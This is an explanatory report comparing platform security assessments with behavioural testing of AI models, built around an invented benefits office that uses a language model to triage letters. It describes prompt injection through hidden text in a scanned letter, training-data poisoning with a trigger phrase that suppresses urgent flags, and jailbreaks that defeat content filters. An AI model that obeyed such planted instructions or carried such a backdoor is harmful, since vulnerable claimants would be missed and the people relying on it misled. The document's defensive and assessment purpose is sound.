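# Platform security checks and model testing for AI systems: what each covers and what neither can replace

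## What the platform check and the model test each examine

Organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) need both platform assurance and model testing. Platform assurance is evidence that the computers, networks and storage around a model meet their security requirements. Model testing provides evidence about whether the model's output is accurate, safe and fair, and whether it stays that way when someone tries to make it fail. Substitution is the mistake of treating a pass on one as evidence for a property that only the other examines.

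In this invented example, a benefits office receives 100,000 letters a month, 2,000 of which are urgent. It uses a certified cloud service to run an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download the numbers set by the model's training. The model summarises each letter for the caseworkers and flags those that seem urgent, such as letters that mention an eviction date, a stopped payment or a threat of self-harm.

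Scanned letters are kept in a storage bucket, a named container for files in the cloud, until the model reads them. An engineer makes the bucket public to try out a new scanner and forgets to make it private again. Anyone who finds the address can now download the letters, including the bank details and medical histories in them. The model's summaries and flags are still correct, and no test letter would reveal that the bucket is public.

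Now suppose the bucket is closed and every security control passes. Encryption is on, only caseworkers can open the files, and the logs are complete. But the model relies too heavily on obvious words. It flags letters that mention "eviction" and misses one from a tenant who writes that the landlord wants the keys back on Friday. As a result, two hundred urgent letters a month go to the bottom of the pile. An auditor who checked the platform's settings would not find the problem, because every setting is correct.

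### The terms

The platform is the hardware, cloud services, networks, serving software and storage that host a model. The model is the trained set of numbers that turns an input (a letter) into an output (a summary and a flag). The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, rather than the developer who trained it or the company that rents out the cloud.

A control is a stated safeguard that an assessor can check, such as "only caseworkers may read this bucket". Security catalogues list hundreds of controls. One common example is segmentation, which divides a network so that its parts can communicate only along permitted paths. Authorisation, often called ATO (authorisation to operate), is a named official's formal decision to let a system run and to accept the remaining risk. The authorisation boundary marks which components the decision covers.

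A certified cloud can still leak data because the customer inherits only some of its security controls. Inheriting a control means relying on one that another supplier already provides and has had assessed. The office inherits the locks on the data centre doors, but it decides for itself who may read its own bucket.

In model testing, TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Sources define these four terms differently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency behind much of the guidance on both platforms and models. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, uses evaluation as the umbrella term for the other three.

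| Word | Meaning in NIST's 2025 outline | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria, by a documented method | Judging whether the model is good enough to sort the post |
| Verification | Evaluation against the specification | Checking that the model meets the written requirements the office gave its supplier |
| Validation | Evaluation against the intended use | Finding out whether the flags get caseworkers to urgent cases in time |
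| Testing | One method of evaluation, which measures a defined characteristic by a repeatable procedure | Running the model on letters that staff have already labelled, and counting its mistakes |

A model can pass verification and still fail validation. If an office's specification defines an urgent letter as one containing any of forty listed words, a model that flags every such letter meets the specification, but it will miss a tenant's letter about a Friday deadline if the letter uses none of those words.

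Other documents group these terms differently. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) pairs verification with validation and test with evaluation, and recommends that different people handle each pair. That is hard to reconcile with a scheme in which verification is a kind of evaluation. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also uses the two pairs, as "V&V and T&E". NIST acknowledges in the outline that usage is inconsistent even within AI, and in August 2026 it was still asking for comments on the four definitions in a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Anyone whose supplier claims to have "validated" a model should ask which requirements the supplier used and whose they were.

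### Security aims and behavioural properties

Platform security has three traditional aims. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the letters, so the open bucket is a failure of confidentiality. Integrity means only people with permission can change the letters, the flags or the model's files. Availability means caseworkers can use the service when they need it. NIST uses the word "secure" only for AI systems that maintain all three "through protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use".

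The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, extend the three aims to models and their data in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study of testing for the Air Force. For a model's file, integrity means that the file on the server is the one the office approved, though the word can seem to describe the model's judgement. A checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, can confirm that the file is the approved one, but not that the approved model was any good. A model that misses 200 urgent letters a month still has integrity if nobody has tampered with its file.

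Safety, fairness and adversarial robustness are properties of how a system behaves. By NIST's definition, which comes from an international standard, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger people's lives, health or property, or the environment. A missed letter about self-harm is a safety failure by this definition, even though no attacker was involved and nobody broke a rule.

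Fairness concerns whom a model's errors affect. A model might catch nearly all the urgent letters from fluent writers but far fewer from people writing in a second language, while its average accuracy still looks good. *Urgent Journal Messages*, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) public record of a tool that flags urgent messages from benefit claimants, lists non-standard spelling as a possible cause of wrong predictions. Good security does not fix this problem, and NIST lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among undesirable outcomes.

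The standard that NIST cites describes robustness as the ability to keep performing "under a variety of circumstances". Adversarial robustness is the harder case in which someone chooses the inputs to make the model fail. At the benefits office, the most likely attack is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, an applicant could add a line of tiny type telling the model to mark the letter urgent. Testers look for such weaknesses by red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result under stated conditions.

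Adversarial robustness doesn't fit neatly under either platform or behaviour. NIST discusses adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) and data poisoning (tampering with training data) under security. But the letter with the hidden line violates no access rule. It comes by post, a clerk with the right permissions scans it, and the model reads it, as it was set up to do. The National Academies describe the same problem in military systems, where an enemy who changes the appearance of an object can fool an image classifier "without going through the traditional attack surface".

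They still consider strong cyber defence the first line against many, probably most, attacks on AI, since corrupting a model usually takes access to the model or its data. They add that older threats, such as software flaws and insiders, frequently outweigh the new ones, and advise keeping the traditional cybersecurity tests while adding tests that attack the AI component. So a secure platform protects the model's behaviour only against people who must break in to change it, and the tenant's letter can go wrong without an intruder.

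In 2023 NIST also said that existing risk guidance could not adequately manage harmful bias or comprehensively address evasion (inputs crafted to slip past a model), model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) or membership inference (working out whose data went into training). NIST (2026) has since drafted a new taxonomy of attacks and defences, centred on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December 2026. A shared list of attacks helps testers decide what to try, but the benefits office cannot use it to predict how its own model will respond.

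### Inspecting a setting and estimating a behaviour

An assessor can establish whether the bucket is open to the public at a given moment by reading its access policy, and a script can do the same for every bucket the office owns. Other platform evidence is less definite. Assessors take samples when there are too many servers or log entries to read, and they use judgement about whether a safeguard is strong enough. A setting that was right when checked can also be wrong a day later.

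Inspecting a model reveals little about how it will behave, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and no single one controls how it handles urgent letters. According to NIST's outline, formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and evaluation results will often show "tendencies or likelihoods rather than definite measures". Testers therefore have to run the model on a sample of inputs and estimate its behaviour from the results.

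Staff at the benefits office assemble 400 urgent letters and run the model on them, and it flags 360. The model's recall, the share of urgent letters it flags, is therefore 360/400, or 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%. With 2,000 urgent letters a month, the model would miss between about 140 and 260. Even this level of precision takes a lot of work, because only 2 letters in 100 are urgent and staff would have to read about 20,000 at random to find 400 urgent ones.

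DWP has published real figures of this kind for the tool in *Urgent Journal Messages*, which covers about 2 million messages a month. In 2024 its recall was 79.7%, so it missed about one urgent message in five. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were urgent, was 15.3%, which DWP attributes to the rarity of urgent messages. The tool is a simple statistical formula that weighs words and phrases, not a language model. Staff still review every message, so an urgent message that the tool misses still gets a reply, but more slowly.

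The recall figure may also be too high. DWP built and tested the tool on messages that specialist staff had flagged by hand, and those staff flagged only messages containing particular key words. An urgent message without those words could be labelled non-urgent, and the test would then count the tool as correct for missing it. Even in a large sample, the labels can miss the same urgent messages as the model.

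Another DWP system is more like the invented office, and there are records of both a platform check and a model test. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, published in November 2025, the system reads about 25,000 scanned documents a day and lists people who may need urgent help. It runs BART, an open-weight language model with about 406 million parameters, on Amazon's cloud with no internet connection. DWP's security team reviewed the platform and found no vulnerabilities. The developers tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, such as domestic abuse, plus some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. The model got through the test set without failure.

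Passing all fifteen tests is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that misses 18% of the letters on some theme would still pass fifteen tests in a row about one time in twenty. Synthetic letters also contain only what their makers thought to include. DWP then had staff review the model's outputs daily in a controlled live setting and adjust its thresholds, and the older casework process still runs alongside the model. DWP reports that precision improved but gives no figure for precision or recall, and the clean security review cannot supply either.

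### Where the two practices came from

Authorisation developed in the US federal government. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 made agencies responsible for the security of their information systems. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, which followed, agencies choose controls, assess them, and submit the results to an official who decides whether the system may run. This framework is separate from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023.

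Model testing has more mixed origins. NIST began measuring automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations, mostly of accuracy and robustness, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies have used for AI since an order of 29 September 2026. The order led to renamed bodies and documents but did not change the legal definition of AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

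Much of the vocabulary comes from software engineering and quality management. NIST takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, an international quality standard, and models part of its outline on a software testing standard. The practice of testing twice, during development and again under the conditions in which people will use the system, comes from defence. The National Academies explain the need for the second round with the example of an AI system trained without data from freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold.

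NIST brought these habits into AI governance with its 2023 AI framework. It adapted a diagram of the AI lifecycle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to include TEVV at every stage. Testers check assumptions during design, assess the model during development, test the whole system when it goes live, and track errors and incidents afterwards. Best practice is for different people to build and verify a model.

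But the framework is voluntary, and it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. An official who authorises a platform can ask whether each control is in place, but cannot judge whether a recall of 90% is good enough until the benefits office decides how many missed letters a month are too many.

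## Deciding which check answers which risk

Before the benefits office commissions either check, it has to write down what it needs to be true. "Only caseworkers can read the stored letters" is a useful claim because a single access policy that lets in anyone else would refute it. "The system is secure" is too vague because nobody could say what would prove it wrong.

The office can then sort its risks in three steps. It lists the claims it needs to make, identifies what observation would refute each one, and works out where someone would have to look to make that observation. A claim goes to the platform check if they would look in the settings, files and logs, and to the model test if they would have to run the model and read its output. Some claims can fail in either place and need both.

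Platform security checks and model testing both leave a few claims untested. The claim "Caseworkers open flagged letters first" could be false even if every platform setting and every flag is correct, and the office would find out only by watching caseworkers work.

The table applies these steps to ten risks. In this version of the example, the office has also fine-tuned its model (trained it further) on 20,000 of its own past letters.

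| Risk | Claim the office wants to make | What would refute it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed letters | Only caseworkers can read the stored letters | An access policy that lets in anyone else | Platform |
| Stolen weights | Nobody outside the office can copy the fine-tuned model | An account that can download the model file without needing it | Platform |
| Swapped model | The model on the server is the one the office approved | A checksum that doesn't match | Platform |
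| Overload | Flags arrive within a day, even in the busiest week | A load test in which the queue keeps growing | Platform |
| Poisoned training data | Nobody has planted letters to teach the model a bad habit | An unexplained change to the training set, or a phrase that switches flags off | Both |
| Prompt injection | Text in a letter cannot change how the system treats that letter or any other | A hidden line that gets a routine letter flagged, or permissions that let the model alter other case files | Both |
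| Leaked personal details | Summaries contain nothing from other people's letters | A summary that repeats a detail from a past claimant's letter | Model |
| Missed urgent letters | The model flags at least 90% of urgent letters | Lower recall on letters that staff have labelled | Model |
| Biased flags | Recall is about as high for people writing in a second language | A gap between the groups wider than the office has agreed to accept | Model |
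| Drift | The flags are as good as on the day of approval | Falling recall on a fresh sample, for instance after a new benefit starts | Model, repeated |

The office has to choose the thresholds, such as 90%, before testing starts. Otherwise people can argue that whatever result they got was good enough.

The entry on stolen weights concerns the office's fine-tuned copy, because the original model's weights (its trained numbers) are free to download and a thief gains nothing by stealing them. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide to securing AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, advises owners to assume that a model that has changed after exposure to sensitive information now contains that information. Someone may be able to extract it with the right questions. The office should therefore guard the fine-tuned model file as carefully as the letters.

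Poisoned training data needs both checks because each is weak alone. Suppose someone with access to the training set adds 20 urgent letters that contain an odd phrase and are labelled "not urgent", hoping to teach the model to ignore any letter with that phrase. A reviewer who reads 500 of the 20,000 letters at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 20. A model test won't help much unless a tester happens to guess the phrase. The record of who changed the training set, and when, is more likely to show who did it. But the original developer may also have trained on poisoned text. The office has no record of that training, so it can judge only by the model's behaviour.

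Each entry marked "both" contains two claims, and the office should name a person responsible for each. Otherwise the security team and the testers may each assume that the other has dealt with prompt injection.

### Where the Defense Department draws the boundary

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has to make this division for everything from office servers to weapons. Its guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI (DoD, 2025) divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer has an authorisation boundary and needs an authorisation to operate, which the model doesn't need separately because it sits inside that boundary.

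The model needs its own evidence. It goes through Assess Only, a process DoD uses for technology smaller than a whole system. A team assesses the model's cybersecurity and adds the results to the authorisation package for the infrastructure. The evidence should include change records, purchasing documents, test results and, where applicable, a list of the model's software components.

Because of this division, a team can usually add a model to an approved system without a new authorisation. The team must still show that the model brings no unacceptable cybersecurity risk, and the authorising official makes the final decision on whether a new authorisation is needed. If the benefits office replaced its model, the authorisation of its cloud service would probably remain valid, but the new model would need its own evidence.

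If the AI system exchanges data with a system outside the boundary, such as the one that pays benefits, DoD also requires a written agreement describing the connection. This is partly to keep network defenders from mistaking the AI's activity for an intruder's.

This scheme is weakest on performance. According to DoD, authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. The performance expectations are in a separate Responsible AI Toolkit and in the plans of individual DoD organisations. Yet DoD also lists bias and drift among the threats to a deployed model, so an official could receive a package that names bias as a threat but gives no figure for how much is too much. Even on cybersecurity, DoD concedes that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

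### What a model can inherit

A model can inherit the protections that a platform gives to anything running on it. Locked doors, backup power and intrusion monitoring protect a model regardless of its quality, so once an assessor has checked them, nobody needs to check them again for each new model. DoD says only that the infrastructure "may" pass on controls in some uses, so the team has to find out which controls its model gets.

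The priority controls that DoD lists for development show the limits of what a model can inherit from its infrastructure. Physical access control applies only to the infrastructure, and consent to the use of personal information applies only to the model. Access enforcement and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, apply to both, so a penetration test of the cloud service doesn't remove the need to test the model.

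A system cannot inherit good behaviour, because behaviour depends on the particular model and on what people give it to read. The benefits office's recall of 90% applies only to one model, one set of instructions and one kind of post. The developer's score on a public test comes from different text, and another office's score comes from different claimants. Either might be a good reason to try the model, but neither shows whether it will catch the letter about returning the keys on Friday. DoD similarly requires an organisation that wants to reuse another's authorised AI system to review the test and authorisation documents and make sure that they meet the requirements of the new use.

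A safety filter is easy to assign to the wrong check. Suppose the cloud provider offers one that blocks hidden instructions. The office can rely on the provider's evidence that the filter is running and up to date. But to find out whether it catches a line of tiny type in a scanned letter, the office has to test outputs using scanned letters.

### Existing controls that AI affects

US federal agencies choose their security controls from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that NIST had not revised for AI when Kressel and colleagues wrote their guide. The group marked 100 of the catalogue's controls as potentially affected by AI. To do this, they considered about 40 threats, many from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, against four parts of a system: its environment (infrastructure and network), software platform, models and data. For each threat, they listed the relevant controls and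 described the residual risk (what remains once the controls are in place).

The marked controls are existing ones with new questions added. Least privilege, for example, is the rule that an account should have no more access than its job requires. An assessor would normally ask which staff can open which files. Kressel and colleagues say the assessor should also ask what the model's plugins can access and what prevents the model from having too much autonomy.

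The notes on residual risk are the most useful part for sorting risks between platform security checks and model testing. According to the notes, there is a limit to how effective controls against prompt injection can be, because malicious instructions can come from any source outside the organisation's control and nobody can scrutinise the model's logic as they could that of ordinary software. The model test has to measure the risk that remains after those controls are in place.

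Kressel and colleagues are less clear about bias. They put fairness outside their scope because it is not directly related to security, but they also include "AI bias" among the threats. The controls they list against it cover such things as security plans, configuration records and the origin of data. One of their interview questions for assessors is what checks exist to ensure that nobody has introduced bias into the model. The expected answer is a fill-in-the-blank sentence saying that certain checks are in place. An office could fill in the blank truthfully, and the assessor still wouldn't know whether the model misses more letters from people writing in a second language.

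Kressel and colleagues also argue that controls on an AI service are typically hybrid: the provider does part of the work, the customer does the rest, and somebody has to write down exactly who does what. A common control, by contrast, is one that an organisation sets up once for all its systems. For logging at the benefits office, the cloud provider might record every sign-in, but only the office's own software can record which letter the model was reading when it raised a flag. If the security plan lists logging only as "inherited", nobody may be keeping the second record.

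NIST is developing AI versions of these controls as overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists a concept paper and an outline but no finished overlay. In the outline, NIST (2026) uses the example of a model that reads job applicants' résumés and predicts which of them will succeed. The outline addresses only the cybersecurity risks, so an employer could apply every control and never learn whether the model rejects good candidates from one group more often than from another.

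The outline also depends on inheritance. NIST may list an enhancement to a control without the basic control because it assumes the underlying IT system already has the basic one. An organisation that uses the overlay as a checklist should first confirm that its system does.

### Google's four parts

Google's approach starts from what an attacker might target. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a 2025 Google white paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, divides the work among training data, models, infrastructure and agents.

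Training data comes first because changing it can affect a model as much as changing code affects a program. Programmers have established ways to review code changes, but a dataset with billions of entries is much harder to review. Grzelak and colleagues recommend restricting access to the data and keeping tamper-evident records of where it came from. They also want red teams to attack the tools that staff use to prepare the data, since tools built in-house often lack strong security.

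Infrastructure includes the servers, the software libraries and the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can do. Grzelak and colleagues say that filters on a model's output are a useful extra layer, but that the fundamental assurance comes from the sandbox's limits. Agents, which are models that can use digital tools on someone's behalf, need a test of the whole system because parts that pass separately can still interact in unexpected ways.

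Models are the only category that falls under both platform checks and model checks. Some model files can run hidden code when a computer loads them, and an assessor can look for that by checking the file's format and source, which is platform work. But Grzelak and colleagues also warn that the same prompt may produce different answers at different times, and that no sample of inputs can rule out bad behaviour on some other, malicious input. Only model testing can address these problems, and only in part. A manager at the benefits office who saw "models: checked" in a report would have to ask which kind of check the assessor meant.

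Grzelak and colleagues define assurance as confidence that controls enforce the organisation's security policies. A model's failure to notice an urgent letter does not breach any security policy, so it falls outside all four parts.

### Who does what

Cloud providers already publish lists of who is responsible for which security tasks. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the division depends on whether the customer rents finished software, a platform to build on, or basic computing infrastructure. Until recently, these lists had no separate entry for the company that trained a model.

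CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Cisco, IBM, Meta and Anthropic. In one example, a prompt injection makes a customer chatbot reveal personal data. The model's developer is responsible for how susceptible the model is and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' processes separate, which limits the damage. The application's developer is responsible for the safeguards that should have kept the chatbot from accessing the data. The deployer is responsible for deciding which data the chatbot could use and for having an incident plan.

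The benefits office built its own application, so it has the last two jobs. The table extends the same reasoning to other risks.

| Risk | Cloud provider | Model developer | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed letters | Supplies access settings that work | None | Chooses the settings |
| Prompt injection | Keeps customers' processes apart | Documents known weaknesses | Limits what the model can reach, and responds to incidents |
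| Poisoned training data | Protects the storage | Answers for the original training data | Answers for its own 20,000 letters |
| Missed urgent letters | None | Publishes general test results | Tests the model on its own post |
| Biased flags | None | May publish general results | Has the duty only if it assigns one |

Biased flags are the clearest case of a risk that no one is responsible for. CoSAI says regulators may ask about bias testing, but none of the eight roles it describes, from data provider to end user, includes comparing error rates between groups. The developer doesn't know who writes to the office, and the cloud provider has no reason to read the letters. The comparison won't get done unless the office assigns it to a named person.

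Weaknesses in an open-weight model can also end up with no one responsible for fixing them. CoSAI holds the developer accountable, but the office downloaded the model for free and may have no contract with the developer. If testers find that the model follows hidden instructions, the office can report the problem and hope for a better version. Meanwhile, the office has to limit what the model can do or stop using it.

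The connections between suppliers are a third gap. CoSAI warns that separate contracts create blind spots when nobody oversees the whole system. Each supplier might meet its contract while the letters still get lost between the scanner and the model.

Courts may not accept confusion about who was responsible as an excuse. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, but in 2024 it had to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) attributes the failure to nobody at the airline being clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise, though this is an inference about the airline's internal arrangements. A clean security report on the chatbot's servers would not have shown whether the fare advice was right.

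### Whether to separate the checks at all

In *AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Spring and Bawa argued that test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for AI should be part of the TEVV that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades, rather than a separate practice. AI is a kind of software, and in their view the features that supposedly set it apart are familiar from other software.

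The first of these features is danger to people. Faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. The second is the need to cope with surprises, as automatic brakes must when a pedestrian steps into the road. The third is unpredictability. Spring and Bawa point to a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where a change to a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of the machine.

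The first two comparisons are sound, and they should discourage anyone from inventing AI testing from scratch. The third is weaker. Spring and Bawa cite Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can prove non-trivial properties of programs in general. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but engineers do prove properties of particular programs. NIST has acknowledged that such proofs are generally out of reach for large models. Repairs differ too, because a programmer can correct the faulty code in a web server and test the correction, whereas no line of code makes a language model miss the letter about Friday.

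Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs different tools and techniques. They mainly want to stop organisations from wasting time and money on parallel testing processes that serve similar purposes. Their proposal wouldn't merge the two checks this report covers, because testing what software does and auditing how its servers are set up were already different jobs before AI.

Cisco, which sells security products, has another reason for combining security and safety checks. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that attackers don't respect the distinction between the two. An attacker might use prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data at the same time, or use a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, to make it produce hate speech. A security team that looks only for theft and a safety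 team that looks only for bad content might each see only half of the attack. The report therefore lists 40 attack techniques and 25 kinds of harmful content in one framework, and suggests testing them together.

That is a good argument for joint testing against attackers, but it helps less when there is no attacker. Chang and colleagues include fairness in their definition of AI safety, but their 25 kinds of harmful content are of the type of malware, harassment and unauthorised medical advice. None of them covers a model that misses more letters from one group of claimants than from others. They also define security and safety separately, as "complementary dimensions" of one framework.

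The argument for separate specialists is mostly that the work takes different skills. Someone who can spot a dangerous access policy may not know how many letters it takes to estimate recall, and a statistician may not notice that the test server is open to the internet. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors whose criteria come from conventional IT may fail to address threats specific to AI. The tools also differ. DoD says its AI scanning tools do not yet replace the ordinary scanners it uses on infrastructure. But separate teams can miss problems that neither is responsible for, so Grzelak and colleagues want AI and security experts to work together from the start.

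The sides disagree mainly about who should organise the work. None of them would accept a correct access policy as proof that the model finds urgent letters, or high recall as proof that the bucket is private. The benefits office could put everyone in one team with one manager and one report, as long as the team checks both the bucket's access policy and the model's recall.

The one real disagreement about evidence is over how much assurance a passed test gives. Spring and Bawa play down the difference between AI and other software here, while Grzelak and colleagues say that a few favourable results give less assurance for a model than for ordinary code. A poor model could also have passed DWP's test of fifteen documents per theme, which supports Grzelak and colleagues' view. A test plan borrowed from ordinary software would need many more cases to support the office's claim about recall.

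## Checking the platform's configuration, segmentation and monitoring

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of controls. Its companion, SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), contains procedures for checking whether the chosen controls work. NIST issued the current revision of the companion in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023. In its summary, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, NIST says that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork", although many assessments are in practice.

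### Inventory and boundary

The assessor starts by listing everything that stores, moves or processes the benefits office's letters. Most of it is ordinary (scanners, the storage bucket, caseworkers' computers, the network), but AI adds parts that an older inventory may not list. The table covers the case where the office also lets its model look up benefit rules and past letters.

| Part | What it does | What can go wrong |
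|---|---|---|
| Shared accelerators | Chips that run the model, often rented alongside other customers | One customer's job reads data left by another's |
| Inference server | Software that loads the model and passes letters to it | An outsider takes it over through a flaw |
| Weight store | Holds the fine-tuned model's file | Someone copies or replaces the file |
| Retrieval database | Holds the rules and past letters that the model looks up | The model fetches a letter that the caseworker has no right to see |
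| Training pipeline | Prepares past letters and fine-tunes the model on them | Copies of 20,000 letters stay on a machine that nobody watches |

In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets containers (packages of software that share a server) use Nvidia's chips. A hostile container could take full control of the server and reach other customers' data and models on it. A month later Wiz described three linked flaws in Triton, Nvidia's inference server. An attacker with no account could get Triton to reveal the name of a private block of memory in an error message, use that name to read and change the memory, and then take over the server.

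Nvidia fixed both problems, but a fix only helps an office that knows it is running the affected version, so the inventory should list version numbers and who installs updates. If the cloud provider runs the inference server, the office should ask the provider to confirm that it has installed the update.

The training pipeline is the part of the system most likely to end up outside the authorisation boundary by accident. If an office fine-tunes its model twice a year on rented machines, those machines belong inside the boundary, even if the office thinks of them as temporary, because they hold 20,000 letters each time.

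The assessor also needs a data flow diagram, which shows every route the letters take and where encryption starts and stops. Drawing one is tedious, but it can reveal forgotten routes, such as the scanner sending a second copy of each letter to another server.

### Choosing the controls

SP 800-53 has three baselines, which are ready-made sets of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. The benefits office holds bank details and medical histories, so it should consider at least the moderate baseline. The office then adds controls for risks the baseline does not cover.

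NIST intends its AI overlays to help with this last step, but the project is running late. On 20 October 2026, following the September order on terminology, NIST changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The project has five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. The only outline so far covers predictive AI, but the benefits office's language model falls under generative AI.

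NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In its January 2026 outline, NIST moved the target to April to June. The project page still listed no public draft in late October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and use will be voluntary.

An assessor can still borrow from the outline. It works through 11 example controls, six of which go beyond the moderate baseline. One of the six concerns people who use the application to extract information about a model or its training data. For the baseline control on least privilege, NIST suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring programs separate identities, each with access only to the data, model files and computing it needs. It also suggests scanning for vulnerabilities on a schedule and after any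 significant change to the model or the pipeline.

NIST warns in the outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. A platform assessor can check that somebody records and reviews each change, but finding out how the change affected the flags requires another model test.

### Reading, asking and trying

Boundary protection (SC-7 in the catalogue) is a good control to follow through an assessment. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* reproduces its text, which requires an organisation to monitor and control traffic at the system's outer edge and at key points inside it, keep publicly reachable parts on separate subnetworks, and connect to outside networks only through protective devices such as firewalls.

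That is too much to answer with a single yes or no, so assessors break a control into determination statements and assess each one separately. NIST does the same in SP 800-171A, a related guide for organisations outside the federal government. One of its statements, as myctrl.tools' *Boundary Protection* reproduces it, is that "communications at key internal managed interfaces within the system are monitored". An assessor at the benefits office would have to identify the key interfaces, such as the one between the inference server and the letters, and check whether anything records the traffic there.

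*800-53a*, a set of online notes on SP 800-53A, describes three ways to assess a safeguard. Assessors can examine documents, settings and activities. They can also interview people, or test the safeguard by operating it under set conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones.

The three methods can give different results, which is a good reason to use more than one. For example, the written network rules might bar caseworkers' computers from the weight store, and the network engineer might believe these computers are blocked, but a temporary rule from last spring might still let them in. Only a test would reveal this. Interviews can uncover other problems, such as three people sharing the password for changing the rules.

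Assessors also choose how thorough to be. SP 800-53A has three levels of depth (basic, focused and comprehensive) and the same three levels of coverage, which is how many items the assessor examines. In NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a basic review of a document looks for the required content and obvious errors, while a comprehensive one analyses whether the document is correct, complete and consistent. "We examined the firewall rules" could therefore mean that the assessor spent an hour reading a summary or a week going through all the rules, and a reader of the report should ask which.

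NIST lets the organisation choose the levels. The benefits office would do well to test every path between its network zones, because one open path can make the blocked ones ineffective, but only a sample of old sign-in records. NIST also recommends starting with controls whose results later assessments will need. For instance, the inventory has to come before the vulnerability scan, because nobody can scan a server they don't know about.

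For inherited controls, the assessor has to verify only that the office inherits and uses them. For example, a provider might offer good intrusion monitoring that the office never switched on for its inference server.

### Probing the paths between zones

Suppose the office divides its network into six zones: scanning, letters (which includes the retrieval database), inference, weights, training and casework. Each zone could try to connect to any of the other five, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 directed paths. The office needs seven of them, and the table shows what happened when testers tried the other 23.

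| From ↓ to → | Scanning | Letters | Inference | Weights | Training | Casework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | – | Permitted | **Open** | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Letters | Blocked | – | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Inference | Blocked | Permitted | – | Permitted | Blocked | Permitted |
| Weights | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | – | Blocked | Blocked |
| Training | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked | Permitted | – | Blocked |
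| Casework | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked | **Open** | Blocked | – |

For each forbidden path, a tester puts a machine in the first zone, tries to connect to machines in the other zone by every method on an agreed list, and records whether anything answers. Twenty-one paths are blocked and two are open. The scanning machines can reach the inference server because the engineer who tried out the new scanner left a rule in place. Caseworkers' computers can reach the weight store for reasons nobody remembers.

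The two open paths are definite findings. Reporting the result as 91% blocked would be a mistake, because an intruder needs only one open path and will look for it. If a caseworker opened a malicious attachment, the intruder would have a route to the fine-tuned model, but would still need a password or a flaw in the store's software to get in.

The blocked paths support a narrower claim than "the network is segmented". Nothing got through between those machines, by those methods, on that day.

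The probes also do not cover misuse of the seven permitted paths. Machines in the training zone are allowed to write to the weight store, and the inference server loads the model it finds there, so an intruder in the training zone could plant an altered model without using a forbidden path. Tight limits on who can write to the store would help, as would a checksum, but these controls are separate from segmentation.

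### Setting off the alarms

FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* sets out the catalogue's system monitoring control, SI-4, which includes monitoring to detect attacks. To test this, the office's testers stage 20 intrusions, including signing in with a stolen password, downloading letters in bulk, copying the model file and trying to switch off the logs. Seventeen raise an alert.

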